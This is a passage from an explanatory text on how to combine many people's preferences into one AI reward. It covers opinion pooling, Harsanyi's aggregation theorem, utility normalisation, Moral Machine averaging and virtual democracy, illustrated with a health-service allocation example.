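Another approach is to require the reward to respect certain preferences. Ge and colleagues considered two such requirements, unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Unanimity means that if everyone prefers one option to another, the reward should rank it higher. Pairwise majority consistency means that if a linear reward can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the method should choose that ranking. Standard training can violate both. Training on majority preferences alone satisfies the second, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair can guarantee unanimity.

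Their own method fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it tries the remaining options in order of their Copeland scores and takes the first one that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. The result satisfies both requirements. This guarantee assumes that a linear reward could produce each person's ranking, which is doubtful for people who use thresholds. The method also replaces ordinary loss-based training with a step-by-step search, so developers can't simply add it to their existing systems.

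Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard loss but change the data. A comparison between two options has a direction, which shows how the features trade off, and a length, which shows how far apart the options are. They prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a linear fit never reverses a unanimous preference, even on pairs nobody compared. If the lengths vary with direction, the guarantee can fail.

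Rescaling every comparison to the same length is easy. Covering all directions evenly is harder, because it may require weighting the comparisons or collecting more of them, and with hundreds of features it could take a very large number of comparisons. Whether the coverage is even also depends on how the designer scales the features, as do the weights that correct for near-duplicates.

Majority consistency can still fail with such data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable. If 51% of people have one set of weights and 49% have another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51% completely, and a shift of two percentage points would make it follow the other group instead. A designer might reasonably prefer a compromise between the two sets of weights.

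Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, make no assumptions about the voters or the data. They add a separate correction to each option's linear reward and use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them to break the cycle, but it never drops a unanimous preference. In the four-plan example, raising T's reward by slightly more than 0.012 would put it back above S.

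The corrections apply only to options in the data, so they can't help the reward function score a new plan or response. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises the linear part for each preference it violates on its own. A higher penalty reduces these violations but requires larger corrections. On a dataset of real preferences with labels from individual annotators, the linear part violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

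## Merging the distributions as if they were opinions about a fact

If the health service can tell respondents apart, it could compute a separate posterior for each person and then merge the posteriors into one distribution over moral weights, instead of training one reward on everyone's answers. Statisticians call this kind of merging opinion pooling and have long studied it, but mostly for experts who disagree about a fact. The classic review, *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), describes the task as combining expert opinions about an uncertain quantity. Whether the same rules suit moral weights depends on whether there is a comparable fact for people to disagree about.

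### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Let $p_i(w)$ be the probability that person $i$'s distribution gives to a set of weights $w$, and let $a_i$ be that person's influence on the result. The influences sum to 1. Linear pooling takes the weighted average:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(w) = \sum_i a_i\,p_i(w)$$

Logarithmic pooling takes the weighted geometric average and rescales it to sum to 1:

$$p_{\text{log}}(w) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(w)^{a_i}}{\sum_{w'} \prod_i p_i(w')^{a_i}}$$

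Suppose two people have equal influence. The first almost certainly puts a weight of 0.9 on life-years, and the second is the mirror image.

| Life-years weight | First person | Second person | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.34 |

The geometric average of 0.01 and 0.90 is 0.095, only slightly more than the 0.09 for the compromise, so after rescaling all three weights are about equally probable. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes the same contrast for language model forecasts, where linear pooling tends to preserve disagreement, while logarithmic pooling emphasises consensus and is sensitive to probabilities near zero.

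A probability of zero acts as a veto in a logarithmic pool but, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out, not in a linear one. This matters for groups A, B and C, whose weights the service is assumed to know exactly. The linear pool gives their three sets of weights probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, which are the groups' shares of the population. The logarithmic pool doesn't exist, because every set of weights has a probability of zero for at least two of the groups. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid the problem by allowing only distributions with no zeros.

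### How small probabilities decide the result

Now suppose that each person's least likely weight has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the compromise has 0.099 instead of 0.09. The linear pool hardly changes. The logarithmic pool puts 0.62 on the compromise, although each person's distribution gives it only 0.099.

A short interview can't reliably distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001. In the earlier worked example with $\beta$ = ½, a single choice of P over Q multiplied the odds of a 0.9 weight against a 0.1 weight by about 55, so one extra answer can change a tail probability by more than a factor of ten. The assumed noise level matters as much. Suppose each person starts with equal probabilities on the three weights and answers only that one question, and their answers are opposite. The logarithmic pool puts 65% on the compromise if the service sets $\beta$ to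 ½ and 93% if it sets $\beta$ to 1. The linear pool puts 33% on it in both cases.

In the symmetric cases, the average life-years weight is 0.5 under both rules, so R has the highest expected reward. If only the first person's tail shrinks to 0.001, perhaps because they answered more questions, the average weight rises to 0.62 under logarithmic pooling, and P has the highest expected reward. Under linear pooling the average is 0.502, and R still has the highest expected reward. The first person has gained influence only because the service is surer that they reject a weight of 0.1.

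Bell-curve approximations make this worse, because the formula for the curve determines the tails. For example, two curves centred on 0.8 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, have a logarithmic pool of the same width centred on 0.5, although each person's curve has only about 0.1% of its probability on the far side of 0.5. If asking the first person more questions halves the standard deviation of their curve, the centre of the pool moves to 0.68.

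The result also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) shows this with two forecasters who agree on the chance of rain but not on how heavy it will be. In the table above, both people give 0.09 to equal weights and 0.91 to unequal ones. If the service listed only those two possibilities, the logarithmic pool would also give 0.09 to equal weights. Splitting "unequal" into weights of 0.1 and 0.9 raises that to 0.32, although neither person's views have changed.

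### The axioms behind each rule

Linear pooling never has this problem, because the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that individuals give to that event (eventwise independence). It also preserves unanimity, meaning that if everyone has the same distribution, the pooled distribution is the same too. Dietrich and List present a theorem from the early 1980s showing that, with at least three possibilities, linear pooling is the only rule with both properties.

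Logarithmic pooling also preserves unanimity about whole distributions, and it is externally Bayesian, which means that if everyone receives the same evidence, the group gets the same result whether it updates before or after pooling. Updating multiplies each $p_i$ by the likelihood $L$ of the evidence, and since the influences $a_i$ sum to 1, $\prod_i (p_iL)^{a_i}$ equals $L\prod_i p_i^{a_i}$.

Linear pooling lacks this property. Suppose the two people in the table see evidence with a probability of 0.9 if the correct life-years weight is 0.9, 0.5 if it is 0.5, and 0.1 if it is 0.1. The weight of 0.9 ends up with a probability of 0.82 if they pool linearly and then update, but 0.50 if they update first. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.61 in either order.

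The gap arises because pooling first and then updating raises the influence of whoever gave the evidence a higher probability. Here, the first person's influence rises from 0.5 to 0.86. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Howard Raiffa and think it may favour linear pooling. If Daniel thought a horse had probably won yesterday and Fang thought it had probably lost, Daniel has the better record once they learn that it won, so Daniel's forecast for today should arguably count for more. Elkin and Pettigrew also show that any rule that satisfies eventwise independence, unanimity and external Bayesianity makes one person a dictator.

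Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth, and that logarithmic pooling suits people who have all seen the same evidence. For people with separate private evidence, they recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. If two people independently assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 to three possibilities, multiplying and rescaling gives 0.99 for the third, since each person's evidence supports the other's conclusion.

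### Evidence about one answer, or conflicting values

Applying these truth-seeking arguments to moral weights requires four premises.

1. One set of moral weights is correct for everybody.
2. Each person's distribution is an opinion about that correct set.
3. People's opinions are evidence, in that they favour the correct weights more often than chance would.
4. The designer is trying to find the correct weights, as opposed to a fair settlement between the people affected.

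A moral realist, who believes that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, accepts the first premise and has a reasonable case for the third. People who disagree about how much waiting should count give each other reasons, and some change their minds, as four of the 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation did. They seem to be looking for an answer, so when someone equally thoughtful disagrees with them, that is a sign they may have made a mistake. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss David Christensen's example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that if they are equally good at arithmetic, both should become less confident.

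The usual reply is that the friends can check the bill and know each other's record at arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable record of getting moral weights right, so it's unclear who counts as equally reliable. A realist can answer that people judge each other's moral competence all the time, by consistency and knowledge of the facts. But this gives at best a rough idea of whose opinion deserves more influence.

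The second premise is harder to defend, even for a realist. A patient who has waited eight years may choose Q because Q would help them. That choice isn't a mistake about the correct weights, because the patient wasn't expressing an opinion about them. Averaging their answer with a newer patient's settles a conflict of interests.

A posterior learned from a respondent's comparisons describes the health service's uncertainty about that person's weight, not the respondent's own opinion. The service may be 90% sure that the first person's weight is 0.9 and 90% sure that the second person's is 0.1, and both can be true. Taking the geometric average of these distributions is like pooling estimates of two different patients' heights. The linear pool still makes sense as the distribution for a person drawn at random. To pool moral opinions, the service would have to ask people how confident they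 are that various weights are correct, which ordinary comparisons don't reveal.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. Multiplying two confident, conflicting estimates of her reward function gives every candidate function a low probability, and rescaling those probabilities probably produces a meaningless result. Since at least one estimate must be wrong, the paper recommends a broader distribution that includes intermediate trade-offs between price and time, so that the assistant can ask Alice before it books. If one estimate were of Alice's reward function and the other of Bob's, both could be right, and asking more questions wouldn't resolve the conflict.

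Someone who rejects the first premise can still use a pooling formula to reach a compromise. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that standard training of language models already does this, producing a logarithmic pool of the original model's probabilities and a distribution based on the reward. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies several models that each train on their own annotators' preferences while staying close to a logarithmic pool of one another's current behaviour. There is no fact for them to discover, so the question is whose preferences the outcome reflects. If each model measures quality against a fixed benchmark, they all end up favouring the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards. In one example, three models end up favouring the response preferred by one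 with only a quarter of the influence, because its reward for that response is six times as large as theirs.

A pooling rule used this way needs a defence as a compromise. The axioms don't automatically provide one, because their consequences depend on what the group is combining. According to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, the same kinds of axioms lead to linear averaging when the group combines probabilities, but to dictatorship when it combines yes-or-no judgments. Logarithmic pooling favours options that nobody rules out, which is attractive in a compromise. But a designer who wants that property would do better to state how strongly each person objects than to rely on the poorly measured tails of their distributions.

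### Uncertainty about morality

A designer may also be unsure which moral view is correct, whatever the respondents think. Baum and Slavkovik define aggregation in this case as the average of the views' scores, weighted by the designer's credence in each view. (One alternative is a moral parliament, in which delegates for each view negotiate.) If the health service had credences of 45%, 40% and 15% in the views of groups A, B and C, this formula would give the plans the same scores as a linear pool of the population.

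The percentages should still change for different reasons. If thousands of people who share group A's view moved into the area, A's share of the population would rise, but the service would have little reason to think A's view is more likely to be correct. A good new argument for A's view should raise the service's credence in it, even if the argument hasn't persuaded any patients yet.

Baum and Slavkovik consider a system that decides whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl" from a social network. Its designers may not know how to weigh a naked child's dignity against the photograph's historical importance. They could poll users, but deciding by poll assumes that users' preferences should settle the question. Merging everyone's views may also be the wrong aim. Someone who objects to nudity can set their own phone to block such images. The health service can't leave the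 choice to each person in this way, because everyone has to live with one plan.

### When people also disagree about facts

People who want different things may also make different predictions. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who agree on a machine's policy before it has observed anything. The policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for both parties, with each judging by their own beliefs. Critch proves that after observations $o$, such a policy must choose whatever maximises

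$$a_1P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o] + a_2P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o]$$

Here $U_i$ is party $i$'s utility, which scores outcomes as a reward does, and $P_i(o)$ is the probability that party $i$ assigned to the observations, given what the machine did. The machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and it shifts influence towards whoever predicted the observations better.

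In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Both would accept a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each expects 27 from it and only 20 from sharing. If they start with equal influence and the cake looks red, Alice's influence rises to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for sharing it and 3 for giving it all to Bob.

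A machine that keeps the parties' influence fixed cannot carry out this bet, and any policy it follows instead is worse for at least one of them. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their influence would never change, and the rule would reduce to maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as the economist John Harsanyi had recommended.

The proof uses a hidden coin that determines whose beliefs and values are correct. A machine that maximises expected utility while learning about this coin follows a Pareto-optimal policy, and its updates have the same form as Raiffa's reweighting. The mathematics is therefore the same as for learning a moral fact, although the coin is fictional. Critch notes that many would call this mixture of "is" and "ought" a type error, but suggests that people who implicitly follow such a policy might feel they had found the answer to a moral question. This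 could explain why moral realism is appealing, but it isn't evidence that realism is true.

The theorem also gives no reason to think that better forecasters have better values. The colour of the cake is irrelevant to who should get it. Both parties want the bet only because they disagree about the odds, and if the true chance of red is 50%, each gets 15 on average, less than they would from sharing. In the health service, the same mechanism could give a group less say over how much waiting matters because it misjudged how long next year's waiting list would be. A designer who thinks both parties are overconfident has a good reason to refuse such a bet on their behalf.

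Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from each other. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn it before betting against him. The theorem doesn't determine the initial influences $a_1$ and $a_2$. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal too, so the parties need some other way to decide how much each of them counts at the start.

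## Averaging weights and adding up rewards

One way to settle how much each person counts is to count everyone equally and take the average. A designer can average people's weights and score each option once, or score each option with every person's weights and average the scores. With linear rewards, both methods give the same result. If $a_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population and $w_i$ is its weights, then

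$$\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot x) = \Big(\sum_i a_i w_i\Big)\cdot x$$

In the health example, the average weight on life-years is 0.45 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.565, which leaves 0.435 for long waits. With these weights, P wins with a reward of 5.65, ahead of R with 5.28 and Q with 4.35. Averaging the three groups' rewards gives the same numbers.

The two methods give the same result only if everyone's weights apply to the same features, understood in the same way. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) call this shared understanding a social grounding. They expect people in fields like medicine to nearly agree on what each value means, even if they disagree about how much it matters. If one respondent took "priority for long waits" to mean years on the list and another to mean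 harm suffered while waiting, averaging their weights would not average their rewards.

Averaging never reverses a preference that everyone shares, because an option that gets a higher reward from each person also gets a higher average. In the earlier example with plans S, T, U and V, pooled training ranked S above T although everyone preferred T. With the average weights of 0.6 and 0.4, T gets 3.70 and S gets 3.60.

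### How the scale decides the winner

The result depends on how large each group's rewards are compared with the others'.

| Rewards used | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5.65 | 4.35 | 5.28 | P |
| Group B's doubled | 6.05 | 7.95 | 7.30 | Q |
| Each group's rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | R |

Doubling B's rewards doesn't change B's ranking of the plans. In the combined ranking, though, R overtakes P once B's rewards are about 1.23 times their original size, and Q overtakes R at about 1.59 times. The health service would therefore need to know the relative scale quite precisely to be confident in P, and it can't tell from comparisons whether a group has larger rewards or just answers more carefully.

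### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding up rewards is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns choices between gambles, such as a 50% chance of P and a 50% chance of Q, and has three premises.

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
2. The group's ranking of gambles also follows expected utility.
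3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group, and if everyone prefers one of them, so does the group.

The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Suppose two gambles give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between their expected utilities for the two gambles, and the same is true of the group. Apart from mathematical oddities, a function that always turns halfway points into halfway points is a weighted sum plus a constant.

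The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose one organ could go to either of two equally needy patients. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the organ to the first patient. But if the group is indifferent between the two patients, expected utility theory implies that it is also indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing either patient directly. A defender can reply that unfair treatment is itself a bad outcome, and that the reward should include a feature for it.

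The theorem also doesn't determine how large the weights in the sum should be. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who has the same chance of being anyone in the group. This observer would maximise average utility, but would first have to know how much a member of A gains from P compared with how much a member of B loses.

The utilities in the theorem describe choices between gambles, but most of the comparisons used to learn rewards are between outcomes that are certain. A learned reward that predicts those comparisons well might not predict how much risk the same people would accept.

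### Comparing one person's gains with another's

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody can compare different people's utilities without making a value judgment, and Kenneth Arrow later built his theory of voting without such comparisons. The objection applies to comparison data because a member of A can reveal a preference for P and a member of B a preference for Q, but neither ever chooses between A's gain and B's loss.

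Even the numbers from a single fitted model are easy to misread. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't mean helping the young patient is nine times as valuable to society.

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for a unit that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Their unit is a change that could be made to any outcome, such as adding life-years. If adding $t$ units to an outcome always raises everyone's utility by exactly $t$, the utilities share a scale. They prove that a planner who relies on this shared scale, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's axioms, must add up the utilities. They don't claim that utilities measured this way reflect what people feel.

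Several units may qualify, and they can lead to different decisions. Suppose the health service measures everyone's rewards in life-years. One life-year is worth 0.1 to a member of B and 0.5 to a member of C, so B's rewards are divided by 0.1 and C's by 0.5. The averages become 10 for P, 24.25 for R and 37.5 for Q, so Q wins. The service could instead measure rewards in points of priority for long waits. That is impossible for group A, which gives long waits no weight, but if A gave them a weight of even 0.01, its rewards in this unit would be so large that P would win.

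Making everyone's weights sum to 1 means choosing a third unit, one extra point on both features at once, and assuming that this improvement is worth the same to everyone. This assumption is more even-handed than the other two, but the respondents' answers can't confirm it.

Caradonna and Raines show that when people follow expected utility, three well-known proposals all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. The proposals are Harsanyi's sum, the sum of utilities after each person's are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the Nash product, which becomes a sum when each person's gain is replaced by its logarithm. If people's preferences are varied enough, every other admissible sum is a simple combination of these three. This answers critics who say that Harsanyi had no good reason to use expected utilities in particular, but the designer still has to choose among the proposals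 on other grounds.

### Normalising each person's rewards

Economists use the term relative utilitarianism for rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up. According to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), one reason to rescale is that nobody can then overshadow the others by reporting extremely high utilities. Several economists have also derived the rule from axioms, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that they justify the rescaling differently. Edi Karni, for example, relies on an axiom of impartiality.

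In the health example, the rule chooses R because of group C. C's favourite plan is only 0.25 better than its least favourite, while for A the gap is 10. Rescaling therefore magnifies C's preferences 40 times as much as A's. Groups A and B together contribute 0.45 to P and 0.45 to R, so R's whole lead comes from C, whose members hardly care which plan the service chooses.

Arrow raised another objection in 1951, that the result can change when someone adds or removes an option nobody would choose. Suppose the planners add a fourth plan that scores 0 on both features. No one prefers it to any other plan, but it stretches C's range from 0.25 to 5.25, so C's preference for R becomes slight again. The averages are now 0.64 for P, 0.62 for R and 0.54 for Q, so P wins.

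Another proposal is to give each person's rewards the same variance, which makes the result depend less on the two most extreme options. R still wins with the original three plans, but P again wins, though narrowly, when the worthless plan is added. Variance also changes when the planners add near-copies of existing plans, whereas the range hardly changes.

The designer can avoid this dependence by fixing the set of outcomes in advance. If the set includes every combination of the two features from 0 to 10, everyone's rewards already run from 0 to 10, because the weights sum to 1 and none is negative. Rescaling then has no effect on the ranking, and P wins whichever plans are available. But someone has to choose each feature's range, and that choice determines how much each person counts.

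### Whether comparison data require an average

Shirali and colleagues argue that an average is the only well-defined choice for a designer with comparison data. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change any prediction about that group's answers, so they require that it not change the combined ranking either.

The average meets this requirement. Adding 10 to all of group A's rewards raises every plan's average by 4.5, so the order stays the same. Maximin, which picks the plan whose lowest reward across groups is highest, does not meet it. With the original rewards, maximin picks R, which gives no group less than 5.05. Adding 10 to all the rewards of groups A and C makes group B's reward the lowest for every plan, so maximin picks Q instead.

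Shirali and colleagues prove that a rule with this property must be a weighted sum of the groups' rewards plus a constant. The combined reward has to change by an amount that depends only on how much each group's reward changes, and under mild conditions only a linear function behaves this way. (Since the requirement is about rankings, any increasing function of a weighted sum meets it too, but it ranks the options identically.)

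The proof assumes that everyone's choices follow the same noise formula, which fixes the scale of the rewards. If some groups answer more carefully than others, the designer doesn't know the scale either. A rule would then have to give the same ranking when one group's rewards are doubled. The only weighted sums that do this in general are those that count a single group, so the argument would rule out the average as well as maximin.

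The theorem also assumes that an option's combined reward depends only on people's rewards for that option. As Shirali and colleagues note, Borda scores keep the same order when constants are added, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they compare each option with others. Range normalisation is exempt for the same reason, as are rules that measure each person's gain from an agreed starting point, since the constants cancel. A designer with a good reason to choose a particular starting point can therefore still apply maximin or the Nash product to those gains.

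The theorem doesn't specify the weights in the sum. Shirali and colleagues consider equal weights the natural choice, but write that the choice of aggregation is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Since the average reward can't generally be recovered from anonymous comparisons, they suggest training a reward model for each type of user and relabelling the comparisons according to the average of the models. The developer then has to train and store a model for every type.

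### The Moral Machine voting system

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights they had fitted to each of the 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, who had made 18,254,285 comparisons in all. Each outcome had 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 kinds of character. A car facing a dilemma would use the average weights to predict how the population would rank its options, then apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings. The averaging happens in advance because a car has only a split second to decide.

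The final vote is unnecessary. The average weights describe one imaginary person, and the predicted rankings differ only because that person's answers are noisy. If $x$ has a higher average reward than $y$, any ranking with $x$ above $y$ is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest average reward then wins, or ties for first, under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all meet these conditions, so the car can skip the vote and pick the option with the highest average reward.

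The team presents this as an advantage, since nobody has to decide which voting rule is best. But the averaging has already removed the disagreement that a vote would normally settle. With the average weights from the health example, 64% of the imaginary voters prefer P to R under the team's noise model, while 55% of the actual population prefer R to P.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the system's choice matched the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual visitors' models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This comparison tests the effect of averaging the models but not how well they represent the visitors, who gave only about 14 answers each. In a simulation with ten features, the models led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time when based on 30 answers per person and 92.4% when based on 100.

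The team also averaged the fitted weights without rescaling them, so visitors who answered more consistently tended to have more influence.

### How often a minority gets its way

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what this kind of averaging does to a minority. They consider two groups, each with identical members, and treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. Only the direction of the average matters, because its length doesn't affect the ranking. If the differences between options are spread evenly over all directions, two arrows disagree on a share of cases proportional to the angle between them. Among the cases that the groups dispute, the minority therefore wins

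$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the two groups}}$$

The formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Cases won by a 20% minority | Cases won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 19.6% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 15.6% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups disagree more. When the groups are almost opposed, the majority's weight vector cancels most of the minority's, and the average points mainly in the majority's direction.

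The problem is less serious when weights can't be negative, as in the health service, because the groups can then be at most 90° apart. Moral Machine weights can be negative, so the angle can be larger. The critique shows that averaging isn't proportional, but replacing it with a majority vote on each case would make the problem worse, because the minority would have no influence if the members of each group all agreed with one another.

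The results are harsher for the minority if people misreport their weights. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly in the majority's true direction. If the minority is 40% of the population, its best reply is to report weights at right angles to the majority's true weights. The majority then reports weights about 42° from its true ones, on the side away from the minority, so the sideways components cancel.

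This is a pure equilibrium, meaning that each group makes one definite report and neither could do better by changing it. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case in any such equilibrium. One exists exactly when the angle between the groups' true weights is below

$$180^\circ - \arcsin\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the minority's share. The limit is about 138° for a 40% minority and 166° for a 20% minority. Beyond it, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the outcome is unstable.

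Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate, provided they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. But their model lets people report weights directly. Someone answering comparisons would have to work out which answers move the fitted weights the way they want. The result is therefore better evidence that averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate than that they would succeed in doing so.

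Another option is random dictatorship, which uses the weights of one person chosen at random. Nobody gains by lying about their weights, and a minority prevails, on average, in proportion to its size. The usual objection is that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen.

### Medians and other compromises

A median is less sensitive than an average to extreme reports. In the health example, 40% of people give life-years a weight of 0.1, 15% give 0.5 and 45% give 1, so the median is 0.5 and R wins. The median would still be 0.5 if everyone in B reported a weight of 0.

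However, the median can leave large groups without influence. If A grew from 45% to just over half of the population, the median would jump to 1 and P would win, whatever the others wanted. With only two groups, as Feffer and colleagues point out, taking the median of each weight lets the majority win every disputed case even when everyone is honest. With more features, the medians can also all be 0. If three people each put all their weight on a different feature, the median weight of every feature is 0, so the combined reward is the same for every option.

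Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, place medians within a larger family of compromises. For a single weight, their method chooses the value $s$ that minimises

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i\,|w_i - s|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The designer sets $p$. With $p = 1$ the result is the median, and with $p = 2$ it is the average. As $p$ approaches infinity, only the largest distance matters, regardless of group sizes. In the example, the life-years weight is 0.5 for $p = 1$, 0.565 for $p = 2$, and 0.55 as $p$ approaches infinity, so R wins in the first case and P wins in the other two.

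Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p$ = 1 utilitarian and infinite $p$ egalitarian, and they use data from the European Values Study to show how the consensus changes between them. These labels are misleading in the health example. The "utilitarian" weight picks R, although P has the highest average reward. The "egalitarian" weight is equally far from A's weight and B's, but it picks P, which gives members of B a reward of only 1 when R would give them 5.05. An even compromise between people's weights can therefore lead to an outcome that is unfair to some of those people.

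### Learning the mixture from further questions

A designer can ask somebody which mixture of rewards produces the best behaviour, rather than fix each person's influence in advance. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) first learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It then places a probability distribution over the weights for mixing these rewards and updates it with answers to pairwise comparisons of the system's behaviour. After each answer, it trains the system using the average weights under the updated distribution. To stop one expert's reward from dominating because of its scale, it divides each reward by the total reward that a system imitating that expert achieves.

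They tested the method in simulated grid worlds. In one, a robot had to deliver packages, and the two experts disagreed about whether it should also help people or clean up. After 25 answers, the robot's behaviour usually came close to the requested balance. In another test, the simulated respondent always preferred breaking more vases, yet the robot broke fewer as training went on. Both experts had avoided vases, and no mixture with non-negative weights can reverse a preference that all the experts share. For the same reason, a mixture would also preserve any bad habit they had in common.

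In MORAL, one respondent's answers determine the mixture, so the problem of combining values becomes the problem of choosing that respondent. The posterior describes uncertainty about which trade-off that person prefers, not how much influence each expert deserves. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid a single mixture by grouping people with similar values and learning separate weights for each group.

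## Letting the learned models vote

A designer can keep a separate model of each stakeholder instead of averaging their weights before the options are known. For each decision, the system predicts how each person would rank the options and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Researchers call this virtual democracy. The system never adds one person's rewards to another's, so the designer doesn't need to know how different people's reward scales compare.

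In the health example, 55% of people prefer R to P and 60% prefer R to Q. R is therefore a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote, whereas averaging picked P. Doubling group B's rewards made Q the winner under averaging, but it wouldn't change any votes. But voting counts weak preferences as much as strong ones, which is a drawback. Replacing P with R raises the reward of a member of C by only 0.25 and lowers that of a member of A by 4.5, yet each has one vote.

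The designer also has to choose a voting rule. If each model voted only for its person's favourite, P would win with 45% and R would come last with 15%. P would also win a runoff against Q, by 52.5% to 47.5%, if group C split evenly. R would win under the Borda count.

### Turning a posterior into a vote

A designer who is unsure of someone's weights can divide that person's vote. The patient in the earlier interview likes Q best if their life-years weight is 0.1, R if it is 0.5 and P if it is 0.9. Using the posterior after two answers, the system can cast 0.04 of a vote for Q, 0.63 for R and 0.34 for P. In a vote between R and P, R gets 0.66 of the patient's vote, because a patient with a weight of 0.1 also prefers R to P.

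Dividing the vote this way accounts for probabilities but not for what is at stake. R gets most of the vote, although P had the highest expected reward for this patient.

The result also depends on whether the predicted rankings include people's mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues drew rankings from each person's noisy model, so someone who is nearly indifferent splits their vote almost evenly. In the health example, Bradley–Terry noise changes the winner, as it did under Borda, with P beating R 52% to 48%. Including the noise brings the result closer to averaging, but it also reduces the influence of people with strong preferences who answered carelessly.

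Errors in the models carry over into the vote, and each Moral Machine visitor had given only a few answers to learn from. Noothigattu and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues later predicted choices better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, which lets each person's model learn from other people's answers too. This probably makes most people's models more accurate, but it can pull the model of someone with unusual values towards the majority before the vote.

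### Food donations and kidneys

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a virtual democracy built for 412 Food Rescue. For each incoming donation, the system had to choose among hundreds of possible recipients, such as food pantries, and trade efficiency against equity. Each stakeholder trained a model of their own views. The models ranked the recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings.

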